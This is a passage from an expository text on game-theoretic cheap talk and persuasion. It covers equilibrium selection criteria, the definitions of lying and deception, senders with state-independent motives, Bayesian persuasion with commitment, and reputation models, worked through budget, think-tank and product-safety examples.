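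*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) traces this objection to Joseph Stiglitz, who raised it against the intuitive criterion. Such tests revise the receiver's beliefs after an unexpected message but not after the expected ones, and the two sets of beliefs may be inconsistent. The same problem arises in the budget example. Once the agencies with the largest needs say "more than $11.33 million", the old top statement comes only from agencies that need between $7 million and $11.33 million, and the legislature should cut that grant from $11 million to $9.17 million. Agencies that need between $10.42 million and $11.33 million would then falsely make the new claim.

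This is a good objection to the fifth premise, but people may not reason that far. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment with the incentives of Mimic in which senders in state 1 kept identifying themselves successfully, although no equilibrium allows it. *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018) tested Farrell's idea directly. Subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, and when senders deviated from it, the credibility of the neologism predicted how they deviated. Farrell's test therefore seems to help identify fragile equilibria, even in games where it does not predict what will replace them.

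### No incentive to separate

Chen and colleagues keep only a small part of Farrell's test. Their condition, called no incentive to separate, requires that the sender in the lowest state like what she gets in equilibrium at least as much as what she would get if the receiver knew her state. Other claims, such as the agency's "more than $11.33 million", don't matter. Every equilibrium that passes Farrell's test also satisfies this condition, as do many that fail the test.

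With a uniform state and squared losses, it is easy to see which equilibria pass. In state 0 the sender wants the action b. If the receiver knew the state, he would choose 0, which is b too low for her. In equilibrium he chooses ℓ/2, the midpoint of the lowest interval. She is content with that if ℓ/2 is no more than 2b, that is, if

ℓ ≤ 4b

An equilibrium with n intervals has ℓ = [1 − 2bn(n − 1)]/n. Substituting this shows that the condition fails exactly when 2bn(n + 1) is less than 1, which is also exactly when an equilibrium with n + 1 intervals exists. So whenever one more interval is possible, the sender in state 0 would rather identify herself, and only the most informative equilibrium satisfies the condition.

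In the budget example, an agency whose project needs nothing would like $750,000. It gets $7.5 million in the babbling equilibrium, $3 million in the equilibrium with two statements and $1 million in the one with three. Of these amounts, only $1 million is closer to $750,000 than a grant of nothing would be.

A claim at the bottom of the scale is credible when claims at the top are not, because the legislature expects agencies to exaggerate their needs and has little reason to suspect one that says it needs nothing. Chen and colleagues also show that the condition follows if the sender can prove that the state is no higher than its true value. A committee that meets behind closed doors can prove this about the length of its deliberations, because they cannot have lasted beyond the time it announced its decision.

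Their other justification relies on a few people who don't behave strategically. Suppose there is some chance that the sender always reports the exact state, some chance that the receiver believes any number he hears, and that a strategic sender never reports a lower number in a higher state. In an equilibrium where a strategic sender in state 0 would like to reveal the state, she must already be reporting 0, along with strategic senders in somewhat higher states. Otherwise only honest senders in state 0 would report 0, and she could reveal the state by reporting 0 too.

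But then she can do better by reporting slightly more than 0. A credulous receiver will respond with an action slightly above 0, which she prefers to 0. Chen and colleagues prove that some report of this kind also gets her a better response from a strategic receiver. She would therefore switch, so the supposed equilibrium is not an equilibrium. The argument works however rare honest senders and credulous receivers are, and a small cost of lying has the same effect.

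The assumption that reports never fall as the state rises is essential. Without it, a version with finitely many states, messages and actions can keep every equilibrium of the original game, including babbling, even after a few honest and credulous players are introduced. In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) restrict both players to such monotonic strategies and find that repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves a single equilibrium. Players who keep adjusting to each other's last move also converge to that equilibrium.

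The condition does not always single out one equilibrium, either. In Chen and colleagues' three-state example, it rules out babbling but allows both an equilibrium in which the sender reveals whether the state is 0, ½ or 1 and one in which she reveals only whether it is 0. The condition also requires a state that clearly counts as the lowest. If the sender wants a higher action than the receiver at the bottom of the scale and a lower one at the top, either end would qualify.

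### Comparing whole equilibria

Zeng's own criterion, persuasiveness, is meant to avoid Stiglitz's objection by comparing equilibria only with other equilibria. Suppose the players are in one equilibrium and somebody proposes another. The proposed equilibrium is more persuasive if it contains a message that meets two conditions. At least one of the senders who would use the message must gain from the change. Those who would lose must still want to switch once the others have, because the receiver will then draw worse conclusions from the old messages.

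In the common-interest game, full revelation is more persuasive than babbling because the sender gains from it in both states. In "I won't tell", babbling is more persuasive because she gains from it in both states. Farrell's test gives the same results in these two games. In Mimic, babbling survives because it is the only equilibrium, whereas Farrell's test leaves no equilibrium.

The budget example shows how senders can end up switching to a new statement even though the change leaves them worse off. With two statements, the agency says "less than $6 million" and gets $3 million, or says "more than $6 million" and gets $10.5 million. With a third, it can say "between $2 million and $7 million" and get $4.5 million. Agencies that need between $3 million and $6.75 million prefer that immediately. Once they switch, only agencies that need less than $3 million still say "less than $6 million",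 so the legislature should grant them $1.5 million. An agency that needs $2.9 million now prefers $4.5 million and switches too, which lowers the grant again. The switching continues until it reaches agencies that need exactly $2 million, and a similar process at the other end stops at $7 million.

So three statements are more persuasive than two. The change from three statements back to two fails because agencies at the extremes of the scale would be worse off whatever the others did. Here persuasiveness supports the same equilibrium as the "no incentive to separate" condition, but for a different reason.

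Zeng acknowledges that the criterion can rank several equilibria in a cycle, each more persuasive than the next. The criterion also only selects among equilibria, so it cannot account for the experiment on Mimic, where subjects settled on behavior that was not an equilibrium.

Other proposals give conflicting results even in the standard example. Chen and colleagues note that when it has several equilibria, a variant of Farrell's test by Steven Matthews, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite rejects them all, while a criterion by Matthew Rabin rejects none. Evolutionary arguments, in which successful strategies spread, do not settle the choice either, because senders in different states want different equilibria. There are decent reasons to use the most informative equilibrium as a benchmark in the Crawford-Sobel model, but they depend on monotonic strategies or on a particular view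 of how receivers interpret a change of habit. They do not carry over to every game, as "I won't tell" shows.

### Lies, deception and damage

A criterion that determines the outcome may not determine which words the sender uses. In the common-interest game, a sender who says "the state is 2" in state 1 and "the state is 1" in state 2 passes Farrell's test, provided the receiver knows the code. The literal meaning of her words comes from ordinary use, while their equilibrium meaning is the set of states in which she uses them. The equilibrium meaning changes with the incentives. If she can say only "low" or "high", "high" means that the state is above 0.4 when her bias is 0.05 and above 0.26 when it is 0.12.

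Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, uses this distinction to define three terms:

- A statement is a lie if its literal meaning is false in the actual state, as the sender knows it.
- A message is deceptive if another message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. More exactly, his belief after the deceptive message is a mixture of the belief he would have had after the other one and a belief that rules out the actual state.
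- A message is damaging if another message would have led him to an action that is better for him in the actual state.

Lying need not deceive anyone. Suppose every agency that needs more than $7 million says "we need the full $15 million". Nearly all of them are lying, but the legislature expects this, so it infers that the need is above $7 million and grants $11 million, as it would if they had told the truth. Sobel shows that every equilibrium outcome of the Crawford-Sobel model can arise from truthful but vague statements, and that any outcome in which talk affects the action can also arise from dishonest ones. Some arguments for selecting among equilibria even lead to dishonest ones. When both players must use monotonic strategies, senders use only the highest available messages in the equilibrium that survives the deletion of dominated strategies, so they systematically exaggerate and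 receivers allow for it.

A true statement can also leave the legislature worse off than a false one. Suppose an agency that needs $7.2 million truthfully says "more than $7 million" and gets $11 million, which is $3.8 million too much. If it had falsely said "between $2 million and $7 million", it would have got $4.5 million, which the legislature would have preferred because it is only $2.7 million too little. The legislature knows this will happen whenever the need is between $7 million and $7.75 million, but it would do worse on average by ignoring the agency.

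A sender can deceive a receiver who understands her habits perfectly. Suppose the manufacturer calls all her safe products safe and half of her unsafe ones too. When she calls an unsafe product safe, the receiver puts the chance that it is safe at 0.57. Her message is a lie, since she could have told him the truth by saying "unsafe". It also deceives him, and it harms him because he approves a product he should refuse. Yet 0.57 is the correct estimate given what he has heard, and over 100 products he gains 40 from the safe ones he approves and loses only 30 on the unsafe ones. If he ignored her messages, she could not deceive him, but he would gain nothing.

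## Senders who want the same decision whatever the truth

The agency in the budget example could make credible statements because a grant could be larger than it wanted. If it always preferred a bigger grant, it would make whichever statement brought in the most money, whatever the truth.

A sender has state-independent preferences if she ranks the receiver's actions the same way in every state. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, give as examples salespeople who earn commission, politicians who want to be elected and lawyers who want favourable rulings. The manufacturer who wants approval for both safe and unsafe products also has such preferences. The argument that talking could not help her ignored the possibility that the receiver might sometimes choose randomly between two actions. That possibility matters for some senders of this type, but not for her.

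### Every message must pay the same

Suppose that in some equilibrium the sender uses two messages, m and m′, and that m gives her the higher expected payoff. Her payoff depends only on what the receiver does, so m is better for her in every state and she would never send m′. All the messages she uses in equilibrium must therefore give her the same expected payoff.

If the receiver has a single best action for each belief and the sender always prefers a higher action, messages that give the sender equal payoffs must lead to the same action. The receiver therefore does the same thing whatever the sender says. With squared losses, the state must have the same average after every message.

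The sender can still tell the receiver things that don't change his decision. If the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, she can truthfully report whether it lies between ¼ and ¾ or outside that range. The average is ½ in both cases, so he chooses ½, as he would have without the report, and she has no reason to lie.

### A think tank with two reforms

The argument about equal actions fails when the receiver is indifferent between two options, because he can then randomise with odds that make the sender's payoffs equal across messages. In Lipnowski and Ravid's main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Whichever is good, the think tank gets 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 if neither does.

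In Wolitzky's version, the lawmaker gets 1/3 from passing the good reform, −1 from passing the bad one and 0 from the status quo. If he thinks a reform is good with probability q, passing it is worth q/3 − (1 − q) to him, so he needs to be at least 75% confident to pass it. Without advice he is only 50% confident, so he keeps the status quo and the think tank gets 0.

Honest advice is not an equilibrium, because a think tank that expected to be believed would always recommend reform 2. But this is:

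- When reform 2 is good, the think tank always recommends it.
- When reform 1 is good, the think tank recommends reform 1 two times in three and reform 2 one time in three.
- If the think tank recommends reform 1, the lawmaker passes it.
- If the think tank recommends reform 2, the lawmaker tosses a coin between passing it and keeping the status quo.

Out of 120 cases, the lawmaker hears "reform 2" in all 60 where reform 2 is good and in 20 where it is bad. Hearing "reform 2" therefore makes him exactly 75% confident that it is good, so he is willing to toss the coin. He hears "reform 1" only when reform 1 is good, so he passes it. The think tank gets 1 from recommending reform 1 and ½ × 2 = 1 from recommending reform 2, so it has no reason to depart from the plan.

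Talk has raised the think tank's payoff from 0 to 1. The lawmaker also gains, by 1/9 on average, a third of what he would gain from knowing the truth. His whole gain comes from the recommendations of reform 1, since a recommendation of reform 2 leaves him no better off than doing nothing. The scheme works because the false recommendations of reform 2 weaken the message the think tank would most like to send, until the think tank gains no more from sending it than from recommending reform 1.

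The think tank can't get more than 1. It would need some chance of passing reform 2 after every message, so the lawmaker would have to be at least 75% confident in reform 2 whatever he heard. That is impossible because his beliefs have to average out to the 50% he started with.

The think tank can also get less. Suppose that each recommendation is right 75% of the time, and that the lawmaker passes a recommended reform with probability s if it is reform 1 and s/2 if it is reform 2. This is an equilibrium for any s between 0 and 1, and it gives the think tank s and the lawmaker nothing. Farrell's test, which rejected every equilibrium in the budget example, helps little in choosing among them. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* that a sender who wants the same thing in every state would like to be believed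 either in all states or in none. The only claim that could pass the test is therefore "I won't tell you", and she gains from that only if the equilibrium leaves her worse off than babbling.

### Filling the valleys

Lipnowski and Ravid show how to find the best payoff for any sender of this type. A reporting rule, honest or not, secures the payoff the sender would get from her worst message if the receiver trusted her to follow the rule and settled any ties in her favour. Full honesty secures 1 for the think tank, because its worst message, "reform 1 is good", gives it a payoff of 1. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that a payoff above what the sender gets from silence is possible in equilibrium exactly when some rule secures that payoff.

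To see why, take a rule that secures the sender a payoff s, and a message under it that pays her more than s. She can dilute this message by also sending it when it is false, which moves the receiver's belief back towards his prior. At the prior she gets less than s, so as she dilutes the message further, her payoff must either reach s or jump past it. If it jumps because the receiver switches actions, he is indifferent at that point and can randomise so that she gets exactly s. Dilution can't fix a message that pays too little, so the sender is limited by the worst message she cannot avoid sending.

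The diagram below shows the result for two states. Let μ be the receiver's probability that reform 2 is the good one, and let v(μ) be the most the think tank can get when the receiver acts on that belief. The double lines show v, and the dots show what talk adds.

```
payoff
   2 |                              ==========
   1 |==========....................
   0 |          ====================
     +---------+---------+---------+---------+
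     0        1/4       1/2       3/4        1
       probability that reform 2 is good (μ)
```

Talk lets the sender build a bridge between two beliefs on either side of the prior, but the bridge has to be flat because all her messages must pay the same. Steg and colleagues put the recipe as "Fill up all valleys and look at the skyline." The skyline is called the quasiconcave envelope of v, which is the lowest curve that never dips below v and has no valleys of its own. With two states the formula is

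v̄(μ) = min { highest v at or to the left of μ, highest v at or to the right of μ }

At μ = ½, the highest value to the left is 1 and the highest to the right is 2, so the answer is 1. With any number of states, the general version is

v̄(μ₀) = max over reporting rules of [ the lowest v(μ) after any message ]

where μ₀ is the prior. (A think tank that could commit to its reporting rule could use sloping bridges too, and would get 5/3.)

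Nothing this simple is likely to exist for senders whose preferred decision depends on the state. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* that even approximating the sender's best equilibrium payoff is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast algorithm that works in every case.

### Why approval leaves nothing to fill

Let μ be the probability the receiver gives to the product being safe. The manufacturer's payoff v is 0 when μ is below ½ and 1 otherwise. Because v never falls as μ rises, v̄ equals v everywhere. At the prior of 0.4, she therefore gets 0 with or without talk.

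Choosing her messages at random doesn't help the sender. To get approval even some of the time, she would need every message to leave the receiver willing to approve, with a belief of at least ½, but his beliefs must average 0.4. If 60 products in 100 were safe, he would approve all of them whatever she said. His decision depends entirely on what he believed before she spoke. Lipnowski and Ravid reach the same conclusion about a think tank with a single reform whose benefit can be any number from 0 to 1, so the result doesn't require that there be only two states.

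Giving the receiver more options of the same kind does not help either. Suppose he can also approve the product for limited use, and does so when he is moderately confident. The manufacturer likes this better than refusal but less than full approval. Her payoff now rises in two steps as his confidence grows, so it still has no valley. The think tank's payoff has a valley because the think tank gets something when the receiver is confident in either reform, but nothing when he is in doubt.

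A sender's payoff can have a valley on a single scale if she prefers the extremes to the middle. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a broker earns a fee of 0.05 per unit traded. Her client currently holds ½, and his ideal holding is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without advice he doesn't trade, and she earns nothing. If she tells him whether his ideal holding is above or below ½, he moves to 0.70 or 0.30 (the fee stops him going all the way to 0.75 or 0.25). He trades 0.20 in either case, so she earns 0.01 whichever she says and has no reason to lie.

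### A second dimension

Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, found that such senders can convey much more when the state has more than one dimension. In one of their examples, which Wolitzky also uses, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. So is the value to him of buying nothing, which only he knows. The seller just wants a sale. If she says which good is better, the buyer expects it to be worth 2/3 instead of 1/2, so the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. She gains equally from naming either good, so he can believe her, and both are better off.

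The general proof is geometric. Suppose the state is a point in a square, the receiver's action is his best estimate of that point, and the sender tells him which side of a straight line it lies on. If she prefers the estimate he makes for one side, rotating the line half a turn swaps the two sides and reverses her preference between them. So at some angle in between she doesn't care which side she reports, and she can be honest. The argument fails on a single scale, where the line becomes a cut-off point that can't be rotated.

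Talk does not always benefit both sides. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that the expert gains from talk if she prefers extreme actions to a compromise between them, but does better to keep quiet if she prefers the compromise. The receiver can also fail to gain, as a larger version of the think-tank example shows. The lawmaker can pass one of ten reforms or none. Each reform costs 0.7 to carry out, and its benefit is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The think tank's payoff is the number of the reform he passes. In its best equilibrium, it recommends only reforms 8, 9 and 10. It names the best of the three 80% of the time and one of them at random otherwise, so the expected benefit exactly equals the cost. The lawmaker always passes reform 8 when it is recommended, but passes reform 9 only 8 times in 9 and reform 10 only 8 times in 10. The think tank gets 8 on average, compared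 with 0 if it stays silent, and the lawmaker gains nothing on average.

### Longer conversations and wasted gains

In some cheap-talk games, a longer exchange allows outcomes that a single message can't produce. But Lipnowski and Ravid show that a sender with state-independent preferences can get with one message any payoff she could get with many. The receiver sometimes benefits from the extra rounds.

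Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, get a stronger result in a model of two groups that may fight. Before both sides choose whether to attack, a member of one group can exchange free messages with a member of the other. Some groups always attack, while others would prefer peace if they felt safe. But every sender, peaceful or not, wants the other side to hold back. If one course of conversation made the other side more likely to hold back, every sender would follow it, so the receiver would learn nothing from it about which kind of group he faced. The proof covers any finite number of rounds of messages and replies. It relies on all senders caring only about the chance that the receiver holds back, so it doesn't extend to cases like the think tank's, where the receiver has two reforms to choose from.

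Cheap talk can be inefficient even when it influences the receiver's decision. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2026) considers games with finitely many states and actions, in which each action is best for the receiver at some belief and the sender is never indifferent between two actions. If the sender's preferences are the same in every state, the outcome of cheap talk is efficient only when the receiver is certain to take her favourite action. In every other case, including every case in which her messages affect what he does, a different pattern of actions would make one player better off and neither worse off.

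The coin toss in the think-tank example is wasteful because when reform 2 is good, the lawmaker fails to pass it half the time, though both sides would benefit if he did. If he passed it every time it was good and changed nothing else, the think tank's average payoff would rise from 1 to 1.5 and the lawmaker's from about 0.11 to 0.19. They can't achieve this by talking, because if the lawmaker always followed a recommendation of reform 2, the think tank would recommend it every time.

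Efficiency in this sense doesn't guarantee that the receiver does well. If 60 of 100 products are safe and he approves all 100, the outcome counts as efficient even though 40 of them are unsafe, because the manufacturer would lose a sale if he refused any.

### Can the indifference last?

In this equilibrium, the think tank must recommend reform 2 exactly one time in three when reform 1 is good, and must never recommend reform 1 when reform 2 is good. Yet it has no incentive to follow this rule, because it gets the same payoff whatever it says and doesn't care which reform is good. Wolitzky suspects that even the slightest private preference would determine its recommendations instead.

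Barton (2022) confirms this suspicion in *Robust Communication*, proving that, in general, a sender whose preferences are even slightly private and still unrelated to the state cannot persuade anyone. Suppose reform 2 is worth 2 + x to the think tank, where x is a tiny positive or negative amount that only the think tank knows and that is unrelated to which reform is good. If the lawmaker still tosses a fair coin, a think tank with a positive x always recommends reform 2, and one with a negative x always recommends reform 1. The recommendation then reveals only the sign of x, so the lawmaker goes back to the status quo. Changing the odds of the coin doesn't help, because it only changes which single value of x leaves the think tank indifferent.

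The equilibrium can survive if the think tank's preferences depend slightly on the state, provided that it values a reform more when that reform is the good one. Suppose the good reform is worth an extra 0.1 to it. When reform 1 is good, recommending it is worth 1.1, so the lawmaker has to pass reform 2 with probability 0.55 to keep the think tank indifferent. When reform 2 is good, recommending it is worth 0.55 × 2.1, or about 1.16, against 1 for recommending reform 1. The think tank now strictly prefers to be honest in that state, and the equilibrium survives almost unchanged. If the good reform were worth 0.1 less instead, the probability would have to be 0.45. Recommending reform 2 when it is good would then be worth 0.45 × 1.9, or about 0.86, so the think tank would prefer to recommend reform 1. No other probability fixes this, and talk has no influence.

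Steg and colleagues work out which equilibria survive small changes in the sender's payoffs when there are two states and the receiver knows those payoffs exactly. No payoff that requires communication survives every small change, but the sender's best payoff always survives some range of them. In the think-tank example, only payoffs of 0 and 1 pass this weaker test. Equilibria with payoffs between 0 and 1 need the think tank to be indifferent whichever reform is good, and a small change in its payoffs generally makes that impossible.

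Barton has a test for any finite number of states, in which a line connects each state to every message the sender uses in it. If the lines form a closed loop, the equilibrium is fragile. If they don't, it can survive when the sender's preferences depend on the state in the right way. The think tank's best equilibrium has no loop, because the think tank makes only one recommendation when reform 2 is good. The equilibria in between have a loop, because it makes both recommendations in both states. Sympathy for the receiver is not always the right kind of dependence. It helps a broker who wants her client to make large trades in either direction, but it can ruin the credibility of one who sells insurance policies with increasing levels of cover.

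A similar problem arises when the receiver has a little information of his own. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) finds that how much this lowers the sender's best payoff varies from case to case. The think tank's equilibrium is among the more robust ones, because a recommendation of reform 1 settles the question completely, so slight private evidence can't change the lawmaker's mind.

So any influence a state-independent sender has depends on her being slightly less indifferent to the truth than the model assumes. The manufacturer's lack of influence depends much less on exact indifference. If approval were worth 1.1 to her for a safe product and 1 for an unsafe one, she would still want both approved, and her messages still wouldn't change the receiver's decision. They could change it only if getting an unsafe product approved were worth zero or less to her.

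## Commitment to a reporting rule, and reputation as a substitute

The manufacturer gains nothing by calling her product safe, because she would say the same about any product. She would do better if, before finding out whether the product was safe, she could commit to a rule for what she would report.

### A test that she cannot fudge

Suppose 30% of products are safe and the receiver still approves only if he thinks a product is at least 50% likely to be safe. The manufacturer picks a test before she knows anything about her product. The receiver sees which test she picked and, later, the result.

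The manufacturer picks a test that passes every safe product and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 products, 30 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones pass, and 40 unsafe ones fail. After a pass, the receiver is 50% confident that the product is safe, which is just enough for him to approve it. She therefore wins approval 60% of the time. With a perfectly accurate test she would win it 30% of the time, and with cheap talk she would never win it.

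*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to run and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants. Her beliefs are correct after every result, but the prosecutor has designed the investigation so that as many defendants as possible get a result that just meets her threshold.

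No test can get more than 60% of products approved. The receiver approves only when he believes the product is safe with probability at least 0.5, and his beliefs must average 0.3, so he can approve at most 0.3/0.5 of the products. The best test passes every safe product, because failing one would lose an approval. It also leaves the receiver indifferent between approving and rejecting after a pass, because otherwise the manufacturer could pass a few more unsafe products and still have them approved.

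The sender gets all the benefit. If the receiver gains 1 from approving a safe product and loses 1 from approving an unsafe one, the 30 safe approvals and the 30 unsafe ones cancel out, so he does no better than if he had refused everything.

When a product fails the test, the manufacturer has a reason to lie, because an honest report brings a refusal and a false report of a pass would bring an approval. If she could change the result, she would report a pass for all 100 products. The receiver would expect this, so his belief would stay at 0.3 and he would refuse them all. She therefore needs to be unable to lie about the 40 products that fail.

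Being able to hide a result does less damage than being able to forge one. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes stay the same if the sender sees the result privately and may withhold it, as long as the receiver knows which test she ran and anything she discloses is true. The receiver can then treat her silence as a failed test.

### What commitment is worth

The picture shows the same result. As before, the double lines show the manufacturer's payoff v at each belief μ. The dots show what she can add by committing to a test, and the circle marks her payoff when 30% of products are safe.

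```
payoff
   1 |                    =====================
 0.8 |                .
 0.6 |            o
 0.4 |        .
 0.2 |    .
   0 |====================
     +------------+-------+-------------------+
     0           0.3     0.5                  1
       probability that the product is safe (μ)
```

In cheap talk, she could only build flat bridges. A sender who has committed herself cannot switch messages, so they may pay different amounts and her bridges can slope. Her best payoff is

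V(μ₀) = max over reporting rules of [ the average v(μ) across messages ]

where μ₀ is the prior. The cheap-talk formula was the same except that it had the lowest v(μ) in place of the average. The curve V is called the concave envelope of v, the lowest concave curve that never dips below v. Here it equals 2μ up to one half and 1 after that.

The value of commitment is the gap between what the sender can get with commitment and the most she can get from cheap talk:

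value of commitment = V(μ₀) − v̄(μ₀)

For the manufacturer, this is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. For the think tank with two reforms, it is 5/3 − 1 = 2/3. Wolitzky shows that the think tank can get its 5/3 by making exactly the recommendations it made in its best cheap-talk equilibrium. The lawmaker no longer has to toss a coin after hearing "reform 2" to keep the think tank honest, so he can pass the reform every time. His average gain is still 1/9.

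Commitment can help the receiver too. The agency in the budget example would bind itself to reveal everything if it could, which would save each side 0.0159. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general rule is that full disclosure is best for the sender if v is convex, and no disclosure is best if v is concave. With finitely many actions, if there is any news the sender would want to share, she nearly always does better with commitment than by staying silent. But if the two sides want the same thing, cheap talk can already give her the whole gain, so commitment adds nothing.

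They also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain, so 60% is the most the manufacturer can achieve with any mixture of talk, evidence and signalling.

The assumption is strong, but some institutions come close to satisfying it. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol any patients, and a drinks company that holds a public taste test cannot hide the outcome. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. But a prosecutor fits the model only if he controls what evidence comes to light. If an unexpected witness comes forward, the prosecutor has to disclose testimony that his chosen investigation would never have produced.

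### Reports that the sender can sometimes alter

Most reporting rules don't fully bind the sender. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2020) study a sender whose reports come from an institution that may give in to pressure from her. Suppose a laboratory tests the product, but one time in five the manufacturer can change the report before it is released, and she then always makes it a pass.

She can compensate by asking for a stricter test. If the test passes only 20 of the 70 unsafe products, 16 of those passes reach the receiver unchanged, and she turns the reports on another 14 unsafe products into passes. That again makes 30 unsafe products with a pass, so a pass still leaves the receiver 50% confident, and she still gets approval 60% of the time.

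This works as long as she can alter no more than three reports in seven. At exactly three in seven, the test has to be perfectly accurate, because her alterations alone get 30 unsafe products through. If she can alter any more, a pass leaves the receiver less than 50% confident that the product is safe, so he refuses everything and her payoff drops from 0.6 to 0. Lipnowski and colleagues show that a small loss of credibility can cause large drops like this one.

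They also find that the receiver can gain when the institution gets weaker, and they call this productive mistrust. For example, a receiver might face 120 products, half of them safe. He fully approves a product if he is at least 75% confident that it is safe, approves it for limited use if he is between 25% and 75% confident, and otherwise refuses it. The manufacturer gets 2 for full approval and 1 for limited approval.

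If nobody can alter the reports, the sender picks a test that passes 45 safe and 15 unsafe products. A product that passes is 75% likely to be safe, so the receiver gives it full approval. One that fails is 25% likely to be safe and still gets limited approval. The sender's average payoff is 1.5, and the receiver does no better than if he had approved everything for limited use.

If she can alter one report in three, a pass can raise his belief that a product is safe to 75% only if the test itself makes no mistakes. He then gets a pass for all 60 safe products and 20 unsafe ones, and he knows that the other 40 are unsafe. She averages only 1.33, while he is better off because he can refuse those 40. If she could alter slightly more than a third of reports, she could not get full approval and would get just 1.

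### Building credibility and spending it

A sender who cannot commit to a reporting rule may still tell the truth now so that the receiver will believe her later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender without knowing if she is a friend, who wants what he wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The sender becomes credible by being reliable, and an enemy eventually uses that credibility to deceive him.

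A two-round example shows how this works. In each round the state is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the receiver picks a number from 0 to 1. He loses the squared distance between his number and the state, multiplied by the stakes, which are 1 in the first round and 2 in the second. If the sender is an enemy, the sender gains whatever the receiver loses. The receiver starts out 90% sure that the sender is a friend, and he learns the true state after each round.

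Suppose the receiver expects even an enemy sender to be honest in the first round. If she is honest, she gains nothing in that round. In the second round, where the stakes are doubled, she lies, he moves 0.9 of the way towards her false report, and she gains 2 × 0.81 = 1.62. If she lies in the first round instead, she gains 1, but he finds out and ignores her second report. He then picks ½, which gives her 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and a total of 1.5. She therefore does better to wait until the second round to lie, but if the stakes were the same in both rounds, she would lie in the first.

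The receiver learns nothing about the sender's motives from her honest first report, since a friend and an enemy would both have made it. He is still right to listen in the second round, because his expected loss is 0.18 if he does and 0.5 if he ignores her.

A lie exposes the enemy in this example because she knows the state exactly. If the sender's information is imperfect, a false report may be an honest mistake. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to this case and found that a dishonest adviser can mislead investors repeatedly without their ever becoming certain that she is dishonest. Suppose an honest adviser is right three times in four, and a dishonest one reports the opposite of what she expects and is right one time in four. An investor who is 90% sure that his adviser is honest becomes 75% sure after one wrong forecast,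 and returns to 90% after one correct forecast.

A theorem of Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, which Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 9*, gives a more optimistic result about reputation. It concerns a patient player who faces a long series of short-lived opponents. Suppose they initially see a 1% chance that she will follow a certain rule no matter what. Each time they think she will probably break the rule and she follows it, this probability at least doubles. It can double only six times before it would pass 100%, so if she always follows the rule, at most six opponents can doubt her that much. If she is patient enough, those few bad rounds hardly matter, and she gets nearly as much as if she could commit.

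However, this argument only guarantees her average payoff. It doesn't show that she will stay honest. If opponents observe her behaviour imperfectly, one bad outcome barely hurts a strong reputation, so she does even better by cheating now and then. Wolitzky notes that such lapses eventually wear the reputation away. If opponents remember only recent behaviour, her reputation can also cycle endlessly as she builds a clean record, exploits it and starts again.

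### Honest advisers who shade their advice

Concern for reputation can also make an honest adviser lie. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, policymakers may take her for a racist and discount her advice on everything else. She may therefore recommend affirmative action so that they will listen to her later.

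Morris's model has two rounds, and the receiver learns the true state after each. For example, a reviewer assesses products, half of which are safe, and her evidence is correct three times in four. She is equally likely to be honest, with the same preferences as the receiver, or captured by the industry and wanting as much use of the product as possible. The receiver allows more use the more confident he is that the product is safe.

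Suppose an honest reviewer reports what she finds and a captured one always says "safe". The receiver then judges the reviewer as follows:

| Report | Truth | Probability that she is honest |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | Either | 100% |
| "Safe" | Safe | 43% |
| "Safe" | Unsafe | 20% |

He started at 50%, so saying "safe" damages her reputation even if she turns out to be right. An honest reviewer whose evidence suggests the product is safe must weigh a better decision now against being believed later. With these numbers, Morris's formulas imply that she does better by lying once the later decision matters about twelve times as much as the present one.

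The problem then reinforces itself. If honest reviewers often say "unsafe" about products that look safe, "safe" becomes even more suspicious. "Unsafe" also carries less information, so saying it falsely does less harm to the current decision. Morris proves that if the later round matters enough, the receiver learns nothing in the first.

The receiver may still be better off tracking reputations. A captured reviewer sometimes tells the truth to protect her reputation, and the reports help the receiver learn what sort of reviewer he has. Morris shows that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice. When the first decision matters more than the second, there is an equilibrium in which honest reviewers tell the truth, so the receiver gets the benefits without losing honest advice.

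The distortion arises because the receiver suspects a bias in one direction. The enemy in Sobel's model wants the receiver to be wrong whatever the truth is, so neither report looks suspicious in itself and a friend can be honest. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, find circumstances in which unbiased experts take the politically incorrect position for the sake of their reputation.

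### Counting messages

In all these reputation models, the receiver eventually gets some evidence of whether the sender told the truth. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, asks what repetition can achieve when the receiver never gets such evidence and the sender never learns what the receiver did with her advice. The receiver can still count how often she sends each message.

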